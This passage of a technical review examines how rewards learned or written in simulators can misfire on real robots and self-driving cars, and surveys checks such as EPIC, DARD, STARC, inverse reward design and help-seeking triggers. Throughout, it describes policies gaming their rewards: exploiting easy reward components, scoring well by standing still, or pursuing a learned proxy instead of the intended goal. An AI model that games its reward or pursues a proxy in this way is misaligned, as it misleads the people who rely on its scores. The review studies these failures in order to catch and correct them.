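Under this reward, driving therefore scores higher than staying parked if the car goes more than about 110 metres between crashes. The strictest of the nine rewards, from a project on driving through crowds, requires 1.02 kilometres. (The paper prints that reward's crash return as −515.71, but the reward formula gives about −2,342, which yields the 1.02 figure.) Knox and colleagues estimate that drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States drive about 2,000 times as far between crashes as even this reward requires.

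The comparison is rough because the researchers had to assume some trip lengths and speeds, one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, and the human figures count only crashes reported to the police. Counting minor collisions would narrow the gap, but probably not by a factor of 2,000.

Such a flaw can go unnoticed in a simulator with few crashes. Suppose a bold policy crosses the intersection in four seconds and a careful one takes five. A safe crossing earns the bold policy 0.80 points and the careful one 0.75. If simulated drivers always brake in time, neither policy crashes, and the bold one really is better. Now suppose that on a real road the bold policy crashes once in 500 crossings and the careful one still never does. The bold policy's average falls only to 0.80 − 10.9/500 ≈ 0.78. Few people would accept a crash every 500 crossings to save one second each time, but under this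 reward the bold policy scores higher until it crashes about once in 218 crossings.

Ending a simulated trip after a collision can hide a flaw in the reward. According to Knox and colleagues, the original CARLA reward gives one point per metre of progress but subtracts only 0.00002 points for a collision that wrecks the car. A trained car still has a reason to avoid other vehicles, because a collision ends the trip and loses it the points for the remaining distance. Someone watching the simulation could easily conclude that the car had learned to value safety. But a crash one metre from the destination would score about 1,000 points, compared with 1,003 for arriving safely. A real car can often drive on after hitting a cyclist, and if the trip doesn't end, almost nothing in the reward discourages the collision.

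An agent that drives badly may learn from a large penalty never to move, so designers have a reason to keep penalties small. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the car improves. To find the true value, they propose expressing every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020.

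### A score learned from Las Vegas traffic

Engineers can avoid handwritten weights, and the simulator's traffic, by learning the score from real driving. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this at the self-driving company Motional. Their planner, DriveIRL, learned from 182,032 eleven-second scenes of skilled human driving in Las Vegas, about 556 hours in total. On the road, it repeats four steps:

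1. *Propose.* Generate between 50 and 150 possible paths, from hard braking to moderate acceleration.
2. *Filter.* Discard unsafe paths. If the car followed the path for one second and then braked firmly, it would have to stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle ahead, even if that vehicle braked hard.
3. *Score.* Use a neural network to score the remaining paths.
4. *Drive.* Send the best path to the car's controller.

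Training adjusts the network's score r so that the human driver's choice becomes probable:

P(path) = exp r(path) / sum of exp r over all the proposed paths

This is the Bradley-Terry formula extended from two options to many. The network scores features such as time to collision, distance to the car ahead and smoothness of the ride.

The learned score depended on handwritten safety rules even during training. The human's exact path is not among the proposals, so the researchers trained the network to choose the closest one that passed a safety check. When they left out the check, collisions rose from 0.1% to 3.6% of simulated test scenes. Closeness to the human's path was also a poor guide to safety. A version without the feature for sudden changes in acceleration stayed slightly closer to the human's path, but tailgated in 2.9% of scenes, compared with 1.5% for the version that had it.

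The team then tested the car on the Las Vegas Strip with a safety driver. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and the safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the safety driver took over only where the rules required it, such as in a construction zone. This shows that a score learned from real driving can work in dense traffic, but the distance is far too short to estimate a crash rate.

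DriveIRL's score contains little information about when changing lanes is considerate, because the researchers removed scenes with lane changes. Although its training data came from the road, the score also relies on a small simulation of other people, since its inputs include forecasts from simple handwritten models. In these forecasts, pedestrians keep walking at the same speed, so the network may receive a false collision warning when a pedestrian is about to stop at the kerb.

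### Learning from simulated crashes

Recordings of skilled drivers contain few crashes, but a simulator can produce as many as needed. In *RELACS*, Çakar, Hamdan and colleagues trained a reward model on videos from the CARLA simulator, which showed competent driving as well as alternatives in which the car went the wrong way or failed to brake. From a short video, the model estimates penalties for infractions, the distance covered and how promising the situation is. It doesn't need access to the simulator's internal state, so it can also score real video.

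They tested it on driving videos from YouTube, alongside two rewards based on video-prediction models. These are the average scores:

| Reward | Expert driving | Near crash | Crash | Rank correlation with the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELACS | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Vista | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| VIPER | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 | −0.25 |

RELACS clearly captured something about real crashes that the other two rewards missed. Its correlation on new CARLA videos was 0.80, but those videos were labelled on a finer scale, so the difference from 0.66 doesn't measure the loss from transfer. The near-crash scores are more worrying. They averaged only 0.10 below expert driving, while crashes averaged 0.38 below it. A policy trained on these scores could have almost four near misses for the same total penalty as one crash.

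The researchers also tested the model on two datasets of recorded driving. On nuScenes, its average score was 0.92, the same as for expert driving on YouTube. On NAVSIM, its estimate of distance covered rose from 0.19 for slowed-down driving to 0.29 for the original and 0.38 for sped-up driving, as it should. Its estimate of how promising the situation was averaged 0.79 on real images and 0.61 on rendered ones. The averages alone don't show whether the driving in the rendered images was worse or the model reacted to their appearance.

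Çakar and colleagues do not report training an agent on the RELACS reward. Their tests therefore show only that it can grade existing driving, which is a less demanding use of a reward than training. Knox and colleagues recommend their sanity checks for learned rewards too, and a simple one here would be to compare the reward's score for a video of a parked car with its score for a drive that ends in a crash.

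Two other projects also take a reward from CARLA to real scenes. *ReSim* (2025) trains a reward model on CARLA's infraction scores. For a real scene, a second model predicts a video of a proposed action's outcome, and the reward model scores that video. A bad action can therefore receive a high score because the prediction left out a crash or because the reward model failed to recognise one. *DriveMind* (2025) compares the spread of its learned reward in a simulated town with the spread over 10,000 views derived from real dash-cam images. This comparison could reveal a large shift, but similar spreads wouldn't prove that the reward kept its meaning, because swapping the scores of the safest and most dangerous scenes would leave the spread unchanged.

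### Leaving the physics to the controller

Engineers can also keep the physics gap from affecting the objective. In *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment*, Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025) separated planning from vehicle control. They trained a policy in a simple simulator without tyre slip, then trained a second network to predict the policy's next four seconds of driving. On the road, this network drives a virtual car that still obeys the simulator's physics, and a conventional controller makes the real car follow about a tenth of a second behind. The virtual car pauses if the real car falls too far back and takes two steps at once if the real car gets ahead.

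On a closed 1.9-kilometre route, at up to 40 kilometres per hour, the real car was on average 2.9 centimetres to the side of the virtual car's path and 6.8 centimetres ahead of or behind its intended position on that path. The largest errors were 18.5 centimetres sideways and 50 centimetres along the path, both at the start.

This arrangement protects the planner from the jamming-door problem, where a reward that was right on average in the simulator became wrong when the odds changed. The virtual car responds to each command exactly as it did in training, so the reward's terms for speed and position still describe the car that the policy is driving. Worn tyres or a heavier load cause tracking errors, which engineers can measure without knowing anything about the reward.

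The protection is weaker for comfort. The reward penalizes harsh acceleration of the virtual car, not of the real car that carries the passengers. When the real car lags by 20 centimetres, the controller's formula adds 0.3 metres per second squared to its acceleration, and the reward doesn't count this addition. Steinecker and colleagues also warn that the method may fail in extreme conditions such as drifting, when the real car cannot follow the virtual one.

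No controller can make other drivers behave as they did in the simulator. The reward in this study covered only following a path smoothly at the right speed, with no other traffic. The study was testing the tracking, so it deliberately did not analyse how well the policy drove. The experiment therefore supports separating planning from control, but it provides no evidence about whether the planner's objective was good.

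### Scores from raters and from replayed traffic

Many current driving models first imitate people and then train further on a score, a stage called *post-training*. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), from the Qwen team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, shows how much the results of this stage depend on where researchers measure them. One of its rewards was the Rater Feedback Score from Waymo's dataset of difficult scenes. People had rated several possible paths for each scene, and a plan receives the rating of the closest path if it is close enough to that path.

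The team trained the model on ratings for 479 scenes from the validation set, where its score rose from 7.95 to 8.45, above the human driver's 8.13. On test scenes, whose ratings it had not trained on, the score rose about a quarter as much, from 7.78 to 7.91. The reward also penalized distance from the human driver's recorded path. Averaged over five seconds, that distance fell from 2.31 to 1.27 metres on the validation set but barely changed on the test scenes, from 2.65 to 2.67. The team therefore treats the 8.45 as evidence that the training worked on those scenes, not that the model drives better than people.

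A second reward came from NAVSIM, which replays recorded traffic around the model's plan. Its score combines progress, comfort and time to collision, and multiplies the result by factors for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Training raised the model's score from 88.2 to 90.7 out of 100. But the model plans only once per scene, and the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever it does, so their drivers can't brake in response to it or retaliate if it annoys them. The team warns against treating the score as a direct measure of how well a model interacts with others, and suggests that further gains near the top may reflect adaptation to the scoring formula.

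They also ran the model in AlpaSim, a simulator where it plans repeatedly and each action changes what it sees next. These results cover 916 scenarios:

| Model | Progress | Close encounters | Close encounters at fault | Left the road | At-fault score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Drive before training on rewards | 54% | 38% | 12% | 24% | 0.27 |
| Qwen-Drive after training on rewards | 48% | 41% | 11% | 12% | 0.37 |
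| DriveWAM | 35% | 56% | 5% | 8% | 0.53 |
| SimWAM | 62% | 35% | 22% | 19% | 0.30 |

Training on the rewards halved the rate of leaving the road, but the car made less progress and had slightly more close encounters overall. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs safety against progress. DriveWAM has the best at-fault score in the table, but the team found that it often stood still or moved only briefly. The score divides the distance travelled by the number of incidents the car caused, so a car that hardly moves can do well even if other cars often come too close behind it. Most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues examined had the opposite problem and scored a crash above staying parked.

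In their survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (July 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues found similar problems across the field. Designers usually set the weights in combined rewards by hand, and a policy can raise its total by exploiting an easy component without driving any better. Most of the NAVSIM scores the survey lists fall between 89 and 92, too close together to separate real progress from chance. The survey recommends using harder scenes and reporting each component separately. It also describes a method that fits a reward model to labels from an extended version of NAVSIM's score, then trains a driving policy on that model. Any mistake in how NAVSIM represents other drivers could pass through the learned reward into the policy.

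### Has anyone tested a simulator-learned reward on real roads?

No published study appears to have retrained a driving policy on real roads with a reward learned in a simulator, or to have audited such a reward while a car trained on it drove on real roads. RELACS comes closest to an audit, using real videos of other people's driving. DriveIRL ran on real roads, but its score came from real driving rather than a simulator. Steinecker and colleagues put a simulator-trained policy in a real car, but its reward was handwritten and they didn't examine it.

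*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers nearly a hundred studies that used CARLA, and most of their policies had not been tested outside the simulator. Yang and colleagues mention several recent tests on real vehicles, but the tests differ too much in cars, sensors, routes and measures to be compared. They don't mention an audit of the reward in any of these tests, although some of the individual papers may contain one.

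A full retraining test would be dangerous in traffic because a new policy makes mistakes while it learns. Steinecker and colleagues cite an earlier project that trained a real car to follow a lane without a simulator, but they consider the method too slow and limited for city driving. Records of human takeovers are safer evidence. Some teams already use them to train policies, and a team could also check whether a reward learned in simulation falls in the seconds before the safety driver intervenes. However, Knox and colleagues point out that these records are biased. A cautious safety driver takes over more often and prevents more collisions, so the same car looks worse by miles per takeover but better by miles per collision.

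## How can a changed objective be caught and corrected before deployment?

If a team can't safely test a new policy in traffic, it can still examine the learned reward R̂. The easiest check uses recordings from the target environment. People operate the robot and rank the attempts by the intended objective R, and the team compares this ranking with the one R̂ produces, as in the test with the remote-controlled robot and the scissors. If R is numerical, the team can also correlate the total scores that R and R̂ give the attempts.

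This check covers only the behaviour in the recordings, so it can be badly misleading. To demonstrate this, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called *Mirage* for a maze in which a point must go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. An expert never goes there, so the two rewards' totals agreed almost perfectly on recordings of the expert. But a new policy trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. The recordings should therefore include clumsy, aimless and deliberately bad attempts as well as skilled ones.

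### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A team can also compare two rewards step by step. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because potential shaping and a change of scale alter the numbers without altering the best policy. Gleave and colleagues' measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), removes both. It first replaces each reward with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

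The average is over states S and S′ and actions A, which the team draws independently from distributions it chooses. If shaping raises the potential of s′ by 10, R(s, a, s′) rises by 10γ and the term γR(s′, A, S′) falls by 10γ, so the two changes cancel.

The second step is to compute the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is

D = √(1 − ρ) / √2

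It is 0 if the rewards rise and fall together, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites.

The ice robot shows how much depends on the choice of transitions. R is ground speed and R̂ is wheel speed. On dry ground, both rewards give policy A 2.0 and policy B 1.0. On ice, R̂ still gives 2.0 and 1.0, but R gives 0.4 and 0.9. Suppose the sample contains equally many steps from A and B. (The calculation leaves out the shaping step, which would make little or no difference here.)

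| Share of steps on ice | Correlation ρ | Distance D |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (simulator only) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 100% | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The same two rewards are identical on the simulator's steps and opposite on the target's. If 1% of the steps used to compute the distance between the rewards are on ice, the distance is small, even though a robot that works only on ice would choose the wrong policy every time.

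Gleave and colleagues found the same dependence in their maze. They measured each reward's distance from the true one on three sets of transitions, all from the training maze, and then trained fresh policies both there and in a maze with the wall moved:

| Reward | Distance, random movement | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, training maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
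| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Only the mixture of expert and random steps exposed Mirage, because the expert's steps went around the wall and the random steps strayed from the direct path. For the learned rewards, the distance predicted the results in both mazes. The distance also exposed the adversarial reward, even though the policy trained alongside that reward had scored −5.4.

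EPIC comes with a guarantee for any dynamics:

loss under R ≤ 16K × (size of R) × D / (1 − γ)

K measures how well the sample covers what the robot will do. Under the best policy for either reward, each step can be at most K times as common as it is in the sample. In the ice example with 1% of steps on ice, policy A on ice makes up 0.5% of the sample but all of the robot's work, so K is at least 200. If the sample contains no ice, no finite K exists and the guarantee does not apply.

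All of this requires R, which is rarely available outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest building a stand-in from a large set of human judgements. If the stand-in is within 0.05 of R and R̂ is within 0.10 of the stand-in, then R̂ is within 0.15 of R. They also suggest learning several rewards by different methods and trusting the largest group that agrees. Agreement is weaker evidence if all the data came from one simulator, because the rewards could all share the same error, such as treating the end of the row as the place where customers live.

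### Which steps are possible?

Because EPIC draws S and S′ independently, it evaluates R̂ on steps that no robot could take. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The learned reward was not trained on such steps, so its output there is close to arbitrary and can distort the EPIC distance.

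DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), an alternative to EPIC, draws the next states from a model of the dynamics, so the steps it evaluates are possible or nearly possible. In a simulated arm task, new policies scored 82.3 when trained on a reward fitted to numerical labels and 32.8 when trained on one learned from preferences. EPIC, using steps from random movement, wrongly placed the preference-based reward slightly closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.165 compared with 0.182 for the label-based one. DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the preference-based reward and 0.050 for the label-based one.

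DARD assumes that the dynamics will stay similar after deployment, but moving from simulator to hardware may change them. If DARD uses the simulator's dynamics, it leaves out steps that only the real robot can take, so a team should fit the transition model to data from the real robot. Wulfe and colleagues also warn that DARD works poorly where neighbouring steps all have similar rewards. This happens with many real controllers, which act many times a second and have rewards that change smoothly with distance.

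Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that removes S′-redistribution as well as shaping. One version works as follows:

1. Choose any fixed policy π, such as random movement, and estimate V(s), the return it can expect from each state.
2. Replace each reward with the average of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′) over the next states that the environment's dynamics produce.
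3. Divide each result by its overall size, so that scale doesn't matter.
4. Measure the distance between the two.

The distance d between R and R̂ is zero if and only if the two rewards rank all policies the same way in that environment. Switching from one policy to another that R̂ ranks at least as high can lower the return under R. As a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, this loss is at most U × d for every such pair of policies and at least L × d for some pair, where U and L are constants. EPIC has no such lower limit, and its upper limit also depends on the overall size of R, which can be huge even if the policies' returns hardly differ.

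In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, this distance had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. The distance is harder to estimate in larger environments. In a simulated arm task, the estimate for two equivalent rewards was about 0.9 instead of 0 (the maximum is 2), though the ranking of the rewards was still correct. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, add that estimating V can be as demanding as the policy training that a distance is meant to avoid. They propose a variant of EPIC for data that cover only a few of the possible steps, as robot data usually do.

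The STARC distance depends on which dynamics are used, as the jamming door shows. In the simulator, the correct and reversed scores make pushing equally attractive, so the distance between them is zero. With the real door's 10% jam rate, they rank the two options in opposite orders, and the distance is the largest possible. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be evaluated. EPIC would detect the reversal even on the simulator's steps, because it compares the scores for each outcome and not only their average. If half of those steps are pushes, ρ is −0.78 and D is 0.94. STARC is therefore the better measure if the target's physics is known, and EPIC is safer otherwise.

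### Scenes that separate the goal from a proxy

Computing a distance requires numbers from R, but testing the robot in a well-chosen scene requires only someone who can tell whether it did the right thing. Such a test also works for a goal that exists only inside a policy. *GIFT* (2026) describes people who show a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop. The robot may learn to avoid laptops, when the people meant that it should keep liquids away from anything water can damage. Having the robot carry a dry book past a laptop, and then coffee past a phone, would distinguish these goals.

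This only tests proxies that somebody has thought of. Software can widen the search by keeping a set of candidate rewards and looking for situations where they disagree. *CRED* (2026) does this while learning a reward from preferences. In a route-planning task, it changes the surfaces along the shortest path so that a person has to choose between a short route and a pleasant one. In tests with ten simulated users per experiment, learning was slower or less accurate without either the scene design or the method for generating alternatives to compare. Choosing informative dynamics for demonstrations follows the same principle. A plain sentence may also clarify which reward a person intends. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations with spoken-style instructions, which a language model uses to work out which parts of the scene matter.

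The retraining test is the most demanding of these checks because it takes a full training run and may wear out hardware, but it is the only one that searches for behaviour nobody imagined. In the maze, it would have found the mirage even if nobody suspected that the spot existed. McKinney and colleagues argue that if a method's rewards cannot train a new agent, the method has learned at most a policy, not a reward. A team can accept this limitation if it will only ever use the original policy in the environment where it trained, but not if it plans to retrain on the real robot.

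### Treating the reward as evidence

No list of checks will cover everything a robot meets, so some researchers build the doubt into the robot. In *inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Inverse Reward Design*, the robot treats the reward that its designers wrote as evidence of what they want. The designers chose it because it led to good behaviour in the environment they had in mind. If W is the written reward and R a candidate for the true one,

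P(W | R) ∝ exp[β × (average return under R of the behaviour that W produces in training)]

β expresses how good the designers are at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each candidate R. Candidates that would have approved of the same behaviour in training stay about equally likely, whichever of them the designers wrote down.

Suppose a delivery robot's simulator contains pavement but no wet cement. The written reward subtracts 0.1 points per metre of pavement and gives cement a score of 0, because the designers didn't think about it. On a real street, the robot can cross two metres of wet cement or take a ten-metre detour on pavement, which loses 1 point. Training provides no evidence about cement's true score, so assume it is +1, 0 or −2 per metre with equal probability.

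| How the robot plans | Value of crossing | Value of the detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the written reward literally | 0 | −1 | Cross |
| Averages the candidates | −0.67 | −1 | Cross |
| Assumes the worst candidate | −4 | −1 | Detour |

Knowing that it is uncertain about the reward doesn't help a robot that plans for the average reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case, as Lazzati and Metelli do in the jamming door example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a grid with dirt and grass in training and 5% lava afterwards. A robot that took the reward literally often drove into the lava, while the cautious one reliably avoided it when its sensors labelled each terrain. The cautious robot still did well when it received 50 raw measurements and had no label for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass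 or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target. The cautious robot had to reason from the classifier's output, which made it harder to find rewards that fitted the training behaviour and to estimate their uncertainty.

Worst-case planning needs a reference point, because the zero on a reward scale is arbitrary. Measuring each option against the average behaviour in training worked best in these tests. A more basic problem is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even when it is good. If the unknown surface is a new cycle path, the robot still takes the detour. The true reward also has to be among the candidates. If the candidate rewards depend only on the terrain's colour, probably none of them can match what the designers want.

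Recent work applies the same idea with different methods. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers a range of rewards from demonstrations on a grid with one unknown tile. When the robot planned with the average reward, the estimated value was 8.0 for cutting through the tile and 5.2 for going around it. Subtracting two standard deviations for uncertainty lowered the value of cutting through to 2.7, and the robot went around. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) considers every possible true reward that has a given correlation with the written one, and trains the policy on whichever gives it the lowest score. *The Alignment Auditor* applies the first paper's kind of inference to language models and flags prompts for which the inferred objective can't be trusted.

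### Will the robot know when to ask?

A cautious robot could ask a person instead of taking the detour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) gives a theoretical design for an agent that can get help from mentors. The rewards the agent receives are near the top of the range it considers possible, so it has little to gain and much to lose from an untried plan. In practice, the agent first has to notice that something is unfamiliar.

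Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the far right, then ran it on 1,000 levels with the coin elsewhere. When the agent asked for help, a second agent, trained on the changed levels, chose its next action. The researchers compared two kinds of trigger:

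- *Uncertain actions.* The agent asks if its probabilities for the next action are unusually spread out, or if its favourite action has an unusually low probability.
- *Unusual observations.* A separate network, trained on the original levels, scores how abnormal the current image is. A second version scores the agent's internal summary of the image instead.

The thresholds were set from the original levels. For example, the agent might ask whenever its confidence fell within the lowest 20% of values recorded there. With the action triggers, that threshold led it to ask on about 20% of steps in the changed levels too, and other thresholds behaved similarly. The changed levels evidently did not lower the agent's confidence much.

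Help always improved the results, even when the agent seldom asked. But with the action triggers, the agent rarely asked when it came to the coin. It mostly asked at the wall at the end of the level, after it had already made the mistake of running past the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better than the action triggers and about as well as the observation triggers, probably because some of the help came early in the level.

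A detector of unfamiliar inputs can miss a changed goal because the walls, monsters and ledges look as they did in training and the coin covers only a few pixels. The agent also has no reason to be uncertain about its actions, because it is already good at running right. To find out how much better the requests for help could be timed, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the changed levels to decide when to ask. The one that received the full image asked for help on 11.4% of steps with a coin in view and never without one. The one that received only the agent's internal summary asked on 6.1% of steps with a coin in view and 13.4% of steps without one, mostly near ledges. The researchers conclude that the agent doesn't represent the coin at all. That may be slightly too strong, because Langosco and colleagues' agent reached visible coins a little more often than chance would explain.

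On a pavement, such a detector would probably notice snow or a dirty lens, but it might well miss a customer's door in the middle of an ordinary row of houses. A team that relies on requests for help should at least check that its detector does better than requesting help at random.

### A procedure for checking

The checks complement one another, and a team could run them in this order:

1. Train a fresh policy on R̂ in the simulator. If it fails there, repair the reward or the training before blaming transfer.
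2. Record good, clumsy and deliberately wrong attempts in the target environment, along with attempts by the policy itself. Have people rank them, and compare their ranking with R̂'s.
3. Have people score single steps from the target, including events the simulator can't produce. Measure the distance between their scores and R̂, once on simulator steps and once on target steps.
4. List what all the simulated successes have in common, and build scenes in which each of these differs from the goal.
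5. Train a fresh policy on R̂ in the target, or in the most faithful safe copy of it, and a control on R. Score both policies by R and by R̂.

| Result in the target | What it points to |
|---|---|
| The policy fails, and R̂ scores its failures highly | Goal drift |
| The policy fails, R̂ scores its failures low and ranks the recordings correctly | Capability loss |
| The distance is much larger on target steps than on simulator steps | Goal drift |
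| The policy skilfully pursues the proxy in a scene from step 4 | A changed goal inside the policy, even if R̂ is right |
| The fresh policy scores high on R̂ and low on R, while the control does well | Goal drift |
| The fresh policy scores low on both, while the control does well | A reward that is hard to learn from |
| The fresh policy and the control both do badly | Capability loss, or too little training |

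A single result can mislead. If the reward R̂ is computed from camera images, for example, glare alone may cause it to score one failure highly, so the team should check whether it repeatedly overrates the same kind of failure. A policy that pursues the proxy clumsily has probably lost a skill as well as the intended goal, and the team needs to repair both.

The remedy for goal drift is new information about R. People can compare clips from the target and from the fresh policy of step 5, and engineers can add missing events to the simulator. If the changed goal is inside the policy, the team should vary the misleading coincidence in training, or use minimax-regret training to look for such cases. Capability loss calls for more practice, wider randomization or a better model of the dynamics, but only after the reward has passed its checks, because better predictions can make a robot with a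 wrong reward behave worse. The team should repeat steps 2 to 5 after changing the gripper, camera or discount factor, since any such change can invalidate an earlier pass.
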